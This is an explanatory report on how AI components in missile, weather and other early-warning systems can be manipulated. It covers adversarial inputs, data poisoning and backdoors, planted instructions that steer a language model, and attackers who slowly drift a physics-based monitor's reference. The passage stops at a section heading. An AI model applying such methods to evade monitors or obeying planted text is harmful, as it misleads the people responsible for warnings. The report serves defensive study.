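# Manipulated AI Outputs in Alerting and Early-Warning Systems

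## How a warning chain works and where AI is used in it

An early-warning system detects a dangerous event and warns the people who must act before the harm arrives. Governments run such systems for missile attacks, earthquakes, tsunamis and severe weather, and some schools and public buildings run smaller ones that search camera footage for guns. These systems must separate real events from noise, usually very quickly. Operators increasingly give part of that work to AI, mostly machine-learning software that learns from past examples which signals matter.

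Manipulation here means deliberately changing an AI component's inputs, training data or instructions so that it reports something false. This can cause a false alarm, which has no real event behind it, or a suppressed alarm, where an adversary prevents any alarm about a real event from reaching the people who must respond. Most documented failures of warning systems were accidents, and they remain the best record of how a wrong report spreads and what stops it.

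In a warning chain, a report passes from a sensor to a detector, is combined with other sources, and is then assessed by people. The remaining stages are the alert, the action and, if needed, the cancellation. The main example here is the United States missile-warning chain, because its public record is unusually full.

### From the launch to the president

The first sign of a ballistic missile launch is the heat of the engine's plume, which infrared sensors on satellites detect. The United States relies on the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose satellites fly in geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force sent the last two Defense Support Program satellites, part of a series dating from 1970, to a graveyard orbit in September 2026. Many descriptions that still list these satellites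 are therefore out of date.

The satellites send their measurements to ground stations. Software at the main station, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, turns the measurements into event reports that give the launch location, heading and probable missile type. If two satellites detect the same plume from different angles, the software can calculate the missile's track in three dimensions. Later, once the missile has climbed above their horizon, large radars in Greenland, California, England and elsewhere measure its position and speed, and computers use the resulting track to predict where it will land.

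A US Strategic Command instruction from 2011 sets out how these data must be handled, dividing warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Hayes (2026) quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that the command may have replaced it since. Detection means picking out an event such as a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means determining whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, based on its location and heading. Notification means sending the result to command centres by data link or voice.

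People enter the warning chain early. Crews who tracked Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 describe their part in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. Tones sound, an operator checks the trajectory and the track's developing profile, and a second experienced operator confirms it. The crew then notifies the Combined Space Operations Center in California, where staff work out which bases, ships and people are in the risk area and warn them. Before the second Iranian barrage, in October 2024, the center's staff wrote shorter reporting scripts because, as one of its officers explains in the magazine's *‘Even Better’*, nobody has time to get through the full script during a barrage.

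Warnings of a possible attack on North America go further up the chain. The Missile Warning Center (2022), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, says its job is to combine data from sensors in space and on the ground for national leaders, military commanders and allies. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, then judges whether North America is under attack. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how this worked in the Cold War. NORAD's command director called the sensor sites directly while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call, the Missile Display Conference. The director soon told everyone on the call whether the detected launch was a threat.

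If doubt remained, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a White House memorandum, records one from the night of 14 March 1980. Sensors had picked up real Soviet launches from the area of the Kurile Islands, and the "fan" of one missile, the zone in which it might still land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes later the officers ended the conference because both missiles were coming down in Kamchatka. There was no malfunction or interference. The system had detected the launches correctly but needed a little more of the track for discrimination.

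The president, at the top of the chain, can launch US missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, but nobody can call the missiles back if the alarm turns out to be false. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that Russian missiles would take about thirty minutes to arrive. After subtracting the time needed to confirm an attack and launch a response, he concludes that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

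The 2011 instruction also requires an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. The rule guards against accidental releases, but not against an operator deliberately sending a report because a false track looks convincing. If a unit discovers that it has released a false report, the instruction requires it to immediately send a cancellation message over the data network and announce the cancellation on a voice conference.

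Earthquake early warning passes through the same stages in seconds, so software usually issues the alert before anyone has checked it. For a public emergency alert, only one or two officials may handle the information between the first report and the message sent to millions of phones.

### What a single alarm is worth

At some point software has to turn a measurement into a yes or a no. In the missile-warning chain, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, processed data that exceed preset limits, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, trigger an alert automatically. Four quantities describe how well any such detector works:

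- The *threshold* is the score above which the detector raises an alarm.
- The *hit rate* is the share of real events for which it does so.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of assessments with no real event behind them for which it raises an alarm anyway.
- The *base rate* is how often the real event occurs, before anyone considers an alarm.

People tend to overlook the base rate, and for rare events it dominates the result. Take a detector with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per assessment, and suppose that a real attack is behind 1 assessment in 10 million. All three numbers are invented. Over 10 million assessments there is one attack, which the detector almost certainly catches. The other 9,999,999 assessments produce about 1,000 false alarms. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

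chance that an alarm is real = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With the invented values, this comes to 0.00099, so a single alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. A perfect hit rate would barely change that chance, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise it to about 1 in 100.

The base rate can change the answer just as much. If officers in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 per assessment (again an invented figure), an alarm from the same detector is about as likely to be real as false. An adversary who wanted people to believe a false alarm would therefore have good reason to wait for a crisis.

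Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, but it also misses more real events, because weak real signals and strong noise overlap. The numbers in the table are all invented. They are based on the assumption that the scores of noise and of real attacks follow bell curves of equal width, with centres about six standard deviations apart, and that the base rate stays at 1 in 10 million. The middle row shows the detector from the example.

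| Threshold (standard deviations above average noise) | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Real attacks missed | Chance that one alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.998 | about 1 in 640 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.90 | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 12 |

Even at the strictest setting, most alarms are false and the detector misses one attack in ten. No threshold avoids this problem, but a better detector would, because it would move the two curves further apart. Separate evidence would also help, which is why US practice requires confirmation from a second type of sensor before officers treat an attack warning as valid.

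The 2011 instruction explicitly accepts the same trade-off. It says the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". It also sets the rate differently for different users. For short-range missiles fired at troops in a region, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, because taking cover unnecessarily does little harm. Strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear retaliation, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that such clear information is often available.

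Figures for missile warning are scarce. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force article, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A real event is any launch, whether or not it is an attack. These figures imply five or six real launches a month, but Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two sources probably count different things. Either way, operators spend much of their time rejecting tracks that are not missiles, and this workload led the Space Force to machine learning.

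### Where AI is in use, in development or only proposed

Much of the missile-warning system is secret, and public statements about its use of AI vary in how much they prove. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that countries have begun integrating advanced AI into nuclear command systems, but they infer this from official priorities and AI companies' work with US nuclear laboratories. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated and still dependent on human operators to interpret incoming data.

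The strongest evidence of AI in operation concerns the ground software that processes satellite data. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted a new version for operational use under the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) programme. Space Operations Command's announcement promises more speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack but does not mention AI. The contractor, SciTec (2025), states that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive, so that crews can detect fainter threats sooner. SciTec gives no false-alarm figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether the gain in sensitivity comes from a better detector or merely from a lower threshold.

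It is also uncertain how widely this software is now used. The 11th Squadron's operations centre deals with regional events and technical intelligence. The 2nd Squadron, which has the round-the-clock national warning mission, is due to start using FORGE by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. The plan is for FORGE to process all satellite data centrally and later take in data from the ground radars. The same software would then handle both kinds of evidence that officers compare when they check an alarm.

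The fate of a second project is less certain. In 2022 a Space Force team won an internal competition with a proposal to use machine learning to filter out false missile tracks. The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and sorts real tracks from false ones before an operator sees them. Sodders reported in 2023 that, in a study of more than 100,000 tracks, the software cut the false ones by 80 percent and discarded no real event. At a rate of 1,200 false alarms per real launch, that reduction would leave 240.

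The claim that the filter lost no real event needs some care, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the study. If they were as rare as in daily operations, there were only about 80, and a filter that loses 1 in every 100 real launches would still have a more than 40% chance of losing none of them. The study also used recorded tracks, which are evidence about ordinary noise and launches but not about a launch that someone has disguised to resemble noise.

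The Space Force expected to accept the filter by March 2025. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that its developer, Northrop Grumman, aimed to deliver it early the next year, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 for its first operational use. No public announcement appears to confirm either event. In November 2026, Agahi still described the filter as something Northrop Grumman had been developing in 2024. It may be in use, FORGE may have superseded it, or the Space Force may have dropped it.

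In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited companies to propose a tool that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. DIU's call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires data to appear on a display or in answer to a query within five seconds of arriving, with a goal of two seconds. The tool must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes.

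Operators would see the tool's output on visual displays, and command-and-control systems would receive it over a direct machine link to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Each alert would carry a confidence score, and the tool would have to show the reasoning behind its outputs and their provenance, meaning the record of which data and processing steps produced a claim. DIU wants the alerts to suit three arrangements: an analyst who takes part in each decision, a human who supervises and can step in, and fully automated workflows, in which no person would review the tool's assessment before it reached the next machine. The five-second limit covers only the software and does not require or reserve time for a person to question the result.

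This was a request for proposals with a deadline of 24 September 2026, so it is evidence of intent rather than of a working system. Defence companies are also pursuing AI. Peck (2026) notes in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July, and that BAE and Scale AI have also teamed up on missile defence.

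Other uses are mainly proposals. Agahi lists software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect failing equipment from odd patterns in sensor readings. Analysts disagree about whether AI should be used in nuclear warning at all, but most of these proposals, like the track filter, aim to reduce the number of false alarms shown to tired people.

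### Accident, manipulation and intrusion

A false report can enter this chain in three ways, and it may look the same on recipients' screens in each case.

A wrong output may be an accident. Solar glare may score above the alert threshold, a part may fail, or a programmer may have made a mistake. Engineers can estimate from past records how often to expect such errors.

An attack on the AI component can produce a false output even when the computers run as designed. An adversary might stage a heat source that the detector classifies as a launch, or plant mislabelled examples in the software's training data.

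An attacker may also target the ordinary computers around the AI. An intruder could forge an event report after the detector has run, or cut the link that carries a genuine one. The AI component may be working correctly in such a case, and replacing it with older software would not help. The last two kinds of attack can overlap, since an intruder may use network access to alter training data.

A detector's usual error rates are a poor guide to how it will perform against an adversary. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over noise from nature and worn equipment. If an adversary has found an input that reliably triggers the detector, the false-alarm rate for that input is close to 1, and the adversary chooses when to use it. The hit rate from a test is equally poor evidence of whether the detector will catch a launch prepared to evade it.

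The defences also differ, because a manipulated signal can arrive through the sensor, by the same path as a true one, without having to get past the passwords, encryption and software patches that keep intruders out of computers. DIU asks for compliance with a federal standard for protecting sensitive information, certificate-based logins where needed, and software free of serious known vulnerabilities. It prefers companies that can validate their models against representative test cases, but its requirements do not include tests with deliberately manipulated inputs. They do include provenance and documentation of the training data, which would help investigators trace a false report after the event.

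## How an attacker can change what an AI detector reports

An attacker can tamper with an AI detector at four points: the scene in front of the sensor, the data on its way to the model, the training data and, if the system includes a language model, the text that model reads. Researchers call tampering with the training data *data poisoning*. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text that a language model follows as an instruction.

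| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | False alarms or suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Physical access to the area the sensor observes, but not to any computer | Both: a decoy can imitate an event, and camouflage can hide one |
| Data on its way to the model | Control of a sensor, a data link or an organisation that supplies data | Both, at a time the attacker chooses |
| Training data | A way to add or relabel examples before training, perhaps years ahead | Both, but suppression is harder to notice because no alarm sounds |
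| Text | A way to place words in a document or message that the model will read | Both: the text can call for an alarm or explain one away |

Almost everything known about these attacks comes from experiments, and many of those took place entirely in simulation.

### How a small change crosses the threshold

Most attacks on a detector's input follow the same principle. Let *x* be the list of numbers the detector receives, *s*(*x*) the score it calculates and *τ* its threshold, so that it raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) > *τ*. The attacker adds a change *δ* that alters each number by no more than a small amount *ε*:

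false alarm: *s*(*x*) ≤ *τ*, but *s*(*x* + *δ*) > *τ*

suppressed alarm: *s*(*x*) > *τ*, but *s*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ *τ*

The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough to pass for noise, or within what the attacker can physically do.

Suppose a detector takes two inputs, the brightness *b* of a hot spot and the steadiness *m* of its motion, and calculates a score *s* = 3*b* + *m*, with an alarm threshold of 20. (These values are invented.) A gas flare with *b* = 4 and *m* = 6 scores 18, so there is no alarm. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.6, raising both by that amount increases the score to 20.4 and triggers a false alarm. The attacker can also hide a missile launch with *b* = 5 and *m* = 7 within the same limit, because lowering both inputs by 0.6 reduces the score from 22 to 19.6.

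Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off as with natural noise. At a threshold of 21, the altered flare no longer sets off the alarm, but the attacker can hide the launch by lowering each number by only 0.25, instead of the 0.5 needed at 20.

Random noise is much less dangerous than a deliberate change of the same size, because its increases and decreases tend to cancel out. The difference grows with the number of inputs. In a detector that adds up 10,000 pixel values, a deliberate increase of 0.01 in every pixel raises the score by 100, while random changes of 0.01 up or down typically move it by about 1.

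To choose the right changes, the attacker has to know how the score responds to each input. Many experiments are *white-box*, meaning the researchers have the complete model and can calculate this directly. In a *black-box* attack, they can see only the model's outputs, so they may build a substitute model and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original.

### Changing the scene

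The most realistic physical tests used infrared cameras at short range. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology put patterned patches on people to change how much heat they appeared to give off. They filmed from three angles at distances of 2 to 8 metres. The detector found people without patches 98.7 percent of the time. When people wore patches, the attack succeeded in 94 percent of images taken indoors, 82 percent against vegetation and 53 percent in urban surroundings.

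Success depended heavily on matching the pattern to the background. In urban scenes, a pattern designed for that setting worked 80 percent of the time, while one designed for vegetation worked only 31 percent of the time. The researchers also built a panel that can switch patterns electrically, which worked 82 percent of the time against vegetation and 56 percent in urban scenes. Success also varied by detector, from 24 to 86 percent in digital tests on seven of them. Comparisons with other studies are difficult because, as *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) notes, earlier work in this field used inconsistent evaluation methods.

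These results are relevant to cameras guarding a building or a base. They are weak evidence about whether an attacker could hide a missile launch, because a person at skin temperature a few metres away is a very different target from a rocket plume that a satellite observes from about 36,000 kilometres.

An attacker can also use light to add something false to a scene. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs and made a recognition system report a wrong sign of their choice. The equipment cost less than $50, and the attack required access to the sign but not to the computer. The team also built a detector for the projected patterns, which reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false detections) of up to 99 percent. They designed it for this attack, so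 the score doesn't measure how well it would detect a different one.

Evidence on radar is weaker. Synthetic aperture radar builds detailed images of the ground from radar echoes, and military analysts use software to recognise vehicles in these images. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attacker who places four metal reflectors on or near a vehicle without knowing the angle from which the radar will observe it. Their white-box attack fooled one recognition model in 69.1 percent of cases. They state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this type of radar. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, criticise earlier methods for ignoring physical constraints and propose one that resembles electronic jamming, but they too describe its physical use as a possibility.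 The large radars that track missiles work differently, so the 69.1 percent figure does not apply to them.

A person who checks the image itself may catch an attack that fools the software. In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) digitally altered infrared images so that a detector missed targets an expert could still recognise. This check is less useful for radar images because, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, people find them hard to interpret. Analysts therefore depend more on the software, and the attacker has less need to make the change subtle.

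Published attacks on earthquake-warning detectors are hard to find. The closest match is a simulation in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024), in which a classifier identifies an intruder's signal by its frequency pattern. The classifier's confidence that the signal was malicious fell from 95.7 percent to 0.01 percent when the researchers added a second source with a signal nearly 20 times weaker than the intruder's. Earthquake networks also classify waveforms, but they compare readings from many stations, and a single weak source near one sensor would not affect the others.

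### Changing the data on its way to the model

The most detailed experiments of this kind are in weather forecasting. GenCast, Google's AI forecasting model, uses the two latest states of the global atmosphere to predict the state 12 hours later, then repeats the step with its own output. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested whether faint noise in the starting data could make GenCast predict extreme weather that was not coming.

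They limited the noise to 0.25 percent of the standard deviation of the ordinary error in those data. They estimated that an attacker who controlled one of the roughly 100 weather satellites that contribute measurements could introduce more than this. They then chose 100 of the world's most populous urban centres and a random date in 2022 for each, and altered the data from two days earlier. On average, noise of about 0.08 percent was enough to produce a forecast of extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05 percent was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25 percent, the attacks could add 24.6°C to a temperature forecast, 111 km/h to a 12-hour average wind speed or 221 mm to 12 hours of rain.

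The same method hid real events. When the researchers applied it to data from before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the heavy rain disappeared from the forecast for the target region, and the intermediate steps showed a storm weakening believably at sea. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. An attempt to hide a 2006 European heat wave cooled the forecast too much, to 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have questioned.

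Statistical checks offered little protection. Even a test with perfect knowledge of the normal error would have caught only about 3 percent of the heat and wind attacks and 0.2 percent of the rain attacks. The researchers also considered checking every extreme AI forecast against a traditional physics-based model. This might expose an invented storm, but it would miss a real storm that the AI forecast had left out, because a forecast without the storm wouldn't trigger the check.

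The study makes several assumptions in the attacker's favour. The researchers had the complete model, which is realistic here because leading weather models are public. Without it, an attacker who needed 1,000 trials would take about 500 days against a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours. The researchers also altered the processed global grid rather than the raw satellite measurements that forecasters combine to produce it. No one has tested whether someone who controls one satellite could get the same changes through that process. Forecasters also update their predictions continually, so an attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it.

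A second experiment supports the distinction between random and deliberate noise. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, note that random noise in the starting data barely affects the average forecast of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. But they used the complete model to calculate changes to that data that made its 24-hour forecast resemble conditions they had chosen from 120 hours ahead. They concede that a meteorologist could easily spot the crude version of this attack. A subtler version changed only temperature, within one region and without abrupt jumps.

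Forecasters and emergency managers often act on a product derived from the forecast, such as a cyclone's expected track. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a false track and works backwards to the data that would produce it. The study used GraphCast, a public model from Google DeepMind, and separate software that finds cyclones in its output. In one example, the attack diverted the forecast track of Hurricane Maria towards a region with many oil refineries. Shifting a track suppresses the alarm in one place and creates a false alarm in another.

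An attacker's changes can cause far more missed alarms than false ones. Some car-security systems use machine learning to detect malicious messages on a vehicle's internal network. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five such detectors on about 1.5 million recorded messages, changing each data byte by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detectors raised false alarms on no more than 1.8 percent of altered harmless messages, but in one test missed up to 99.7 percent of altered malicious ones.

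The 99.7 percent figure comes from forged messages about a car's reversing lights, and the detectors already missed about 43 percent of those before any manipulation. A result of 100 percent in another test is based on only six messages. Hossain and Moriano also do not claim that the altered messages would still have harmed the car, so some may have escaped detection because they had become harmless. The 1.8 percent figure for false alarms represents an increase from none to 746 for one detector in a single test. Where real attacks are rare, that many false alarms could easily cause a genuine warning to be overlooked.

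### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Developers can add a monitor, a separate program that checks whether a model's output makes physical sense. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested one using simulated data from 100 aircraft engines. One model estimates how many operating cycles each engine has left, and a language model uses the estimate to decide on maintenance. A false alarm sends a healthy engine for immediate maintenance, while a suppressed alarm leaves a failing one in service.

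The monitor relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot increase and cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. It compares each new estimate with up to 30 earlier accepted ones. The first attack added the same fixed change to the readings of every engine. Under a simpler monitor, which only checked that estimates stayed within a plausible range, the attack turned every healthy reading into a false alarm, a success rate of 1.000. The new monitor cut the success rate to 0.142 and flagged every attacked engine before a harmful decision.

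An attacker who lowered the estimate gradually did much better. Each step was small enough for the monitor to accept, and each accepted value joined the history used to check the next one, so the monitor's reference shifted with the attack. The success rate was 0.638, which is an upper bound because the experiment let the attacker replan at every reading and choose any estimate that the permitted sensor changes could produce. Updating the reference only at a physical inspection every 25 cycles reduced the rate to 0.480. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 0.655, slightly worse than the original design, because the reference had become too old to track the engine.

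Arunkumar and colleagues also compared defences on single readings, first against the fixed attack and then against an attacker who knew the defence. The table shows the share of healthy readings that became false alarms.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | not applicable |
| Training the model on attacked examples | 0.037 | 0.485 |
| Flagging statistically unusual readings | 0.000 | 0.504 |
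| Physics-based monitor | 0.006 | 0.046 |

A developer who tested only the fixed attack would choose the defence that flags unusual readings, which did worst once the attacker adapted. The physics-based monitor did far better, but the 0.046 applies to an attacker with a single attempt, not to the patient attacker who reached 0.638.

Suppressing alarms was harder than causing false ones in this experiment, the opposite of the result for cars. The permitted changes could typically lower the model's estimate by 67 cycles but raise it by only about 9. The patient attacker suppressed 22.1% of the alarms for failing engines, with or without a monitor. Which error is easier to cause evidently depends on the model, so operators have to test for both.

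The monitor also gave attackers a new target. It refers suspicious readings to a person, and an attack designed to trigger these referrals succeeded in 96 percent of cases. The system issued no wrong decisions, but staff would have had to check almost every case themselves.

### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning takes place before the detector enters service. The attacker might add mislabeled examples to the training data so that the model learns to treat a certain kind of real event as noise. The attacker might also create a *backdoor* by planting a particular feature in the training examples, so that the model behaves normally except when its input contains that feature. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the test data will not usually contain the feature.

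There is little experimental evidence relevant to warning systems. Deng and colleagues cite work by Chichifoi and colleagues on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Chichifoi's team substantially distorted temperature forecasts over large regions by compromising a small number of participants. Shared forecasting models could be vulnerable to such attacks because they draw on many countries and institutions.

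The Space Force's proposed filter for false missile tracks would learn from recorded tracks, so anyone who could relabel real launches as false ones might teach it to discard similar launches later. That would require access to classified records or to the contractor that prepares them. But a foreign power influences some of the examples without that access, because US sensors record its test launches. In principle, it could avoid testing an unusual type of launch, so that the filter would have no examples of that type to learn from. This would not be poisoning in the strict sense, because every record would be accurate.

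### Planting instructions in text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it may fail to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this without access to the model or its sensors by placing an instruction in a manual, message or report that the system will later retrieve. Such attacks become relevant to warning systems when developers use language models to summarise intelligence or combine it with sensor data.

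The engine study tested this by planting false maintenance notices among the documents the language model consulted. Without defences, the model made the decision the attacker wanted in 39 percent of cases. Marking the untrusted text as such made no difference, and more careful instructions reduced the figure only to 29 percent. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen3-14B, which often chose the wrong level of urgency even without an attack, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

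A fixed rule worked better than instructions to the model. A separate program calculated the urgency of the maintenance from the sensor data and rejected any decision by the language model that disagreed. After that, no planted notice changed the urgency, as expected from the check's design, but planted text could still alter details the check did not cover, such as part numbers.

The rule also depended on correct sensor data. When the attacker falsified the data instead, using the check on its own raised the attack's success rate from 54 to 88 percent. Without the check, the language model had sometimes chosen a cautious inspection, but the check replaced that choice with the decision that matched the false data. Adding the physics-based monitor lowered the rate to 12 percent. The two kinds of attack can also reinforce each other. In one test, the researchers paired false readings with a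 document that attributed the anomaly to an instrument fault, and harmful decisions followed in 67 percent of cases under the more careful instructions.

### How far the results carry over to guarded systems

Several sources advise caution about applying the laboratory figures to military systems. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from US military AI. They judged many of these attacks operationally infeasible because they require too much knowledge of the system and impractical means of delivery. They also pointed out that an adversary has proven ways of hiding things without attacking the AI. The study covered only attacks that hide objects, so its conclusion does not extend to false alarms.

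*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that many academic attacks may fail in real situations. It says an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematically designed input for someone who already has access to the network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. This applies to attacks that come through a network, but not to a decoy placed in front of a sensor.

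Secrecy hides the model from an attacker and usually hides its scores too. A foreign power that stages a heat source to fool a US detector therefore cannot easily improve the attack by trial and error. It might instead build a substitute model and develop the attack on that. Hossain and Moriano calculated their changes on one neural network and reused them on four detectors of a different type, which produced some of their highest rates of missed attacks. But those detectors had learned from the same data as the neural network, and an outsider would not have the data used to train a missile-warning detector.

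A false reading may not produce the action the attacker wants. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) offers a way to calculate which component to attack at each stage when several machine-learning models control one system. In its example, the attacker wants a self-driving car to stop. A false obstacle is enough if the car tends to slow down for hazards, but a car that tends to overtake would drive around it, so the attacker would have to make the whole road look blocked. The paper is a work in progress that uses invented probabilities and reports no measured success rates. Its point still applies to missile warning, where a false track may lead only to a telephone conference and not to a response.

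Public weather warning is more exposed to the attacks in these experiments than missile warning is, because its leading AI models are open to anyone, its data come from many countries, and its forecasts are public, so an attacker can see the results.

### Whether it has happened

No attack on an AI component of a national warning system appears to be publicly documented. Researchers usually mention real incidents to show that a threat is serious, but studies of such attacks mention none on these systems. However, academic papers do not record every incident, and a government could keep a successful attack secret.

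The closest cases these papers cite involve weather data. Arif and colleagues describe a 2014 cyberattack on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which produces the country's weather forecasts. The attack compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite images, but it targeted ordinary computers rather than an AI model. Deng and colleagues mention a more recent French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport, where unusual spikes in the readings coincided with profitable weather bets on Polymarket, an online prediction market. If the suspicion is correct, someone falsified official weather data at the sensor for money, without needing to attack a model.

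## Why several agreeing sensors can be wrong together

Many warning systems act only when several sensors agree, so an adversary who fools one detector may achieve nothing. Missile warning uses a strict form of this rule, called *dual phenomenology*, in which two sensor types that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack warning. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that the United States requires this confirmation before a retaliatory strike and relies mainly on infrared satellites and radars to provide it.

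Two sensors of the same type do not satisfy the rule. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3* notes that US Strategic Command also relies on stereo coverage by two satellites. Both satellites measure infrared light, so a large fire on the ground might trigger both without giving a radar anything to track.

Even when all the sensors agree, they can confirm that a missile is real but not that it carries a nuclear warhead. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes another pairing, infrared sensors with detectors of nuclear explosions, which would answer that question only at the end of the missile's flight. More sensors would not reveal intent either. The Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real, so radars and satellites could have agreed about them while officers still had to work out where the missiles were heading.

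### What a second sensor adds

The invented detector from the first section had a hit rate of 0.99, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a base rate of 1 attack in 10 million assessments. A single alarm from it had only about a 0.1% chance of being real. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates, and the system raises an alarm only when both sensors do. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

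both alarm during a real attack: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

both alarm with no attack: 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Putting these two values into the earlier formula gives a 91% chance that a joint alarm is real. Over 10 million assessments that include one real attack, the expected number of false alarms falls from about 1,000 to 0.1. But the pair misses about 1 attack in 50, while a single sensor missed 1 in 100. A single sensor at the strictest threshold in the earlier table did far worse on both false alarms and missed attacks.

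The multiplication is valid only if a false alarm from one sensor doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. That condition fails when one fault makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together, which is called a *common-cause failure*. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that such failures can defeat the purpose of redundancy. The nuclear power industry led the study of the problem, beginning with a 1975 US reactor safety study. Engineers look for what the components share, such as their design, hardware, installation, maintenance or surroundings.

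A simple way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share *β* of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that also triggers the other sensor, while the rest are independent. If each sensor has false-alarm rate *f*, then:

rate at which both give a false alarm = *βf* + ((1 − *β*)*f*)²

If one tenth of the false alarms share a cause, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is too small to matter, so the chance that a joint alarm is real drops from 91% to about 1%. The table uses the same invented sensors throughout.

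| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Joint false alarms expected in 10 million assessments | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Adding a third sensor exposed to the same cause would barely change these results. Tests may also fail to reveal the problem. If 1 false alarm in 1,000 had a common cause, 10 million assessments would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing no joint false alarm. An operator who had seen none could not tell whether a joint alarm warranted 91% confidence or 47%.

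All these values describe accidents, not an adversary who can produce the common cause at will.

### What an attacker needs under different voting rules

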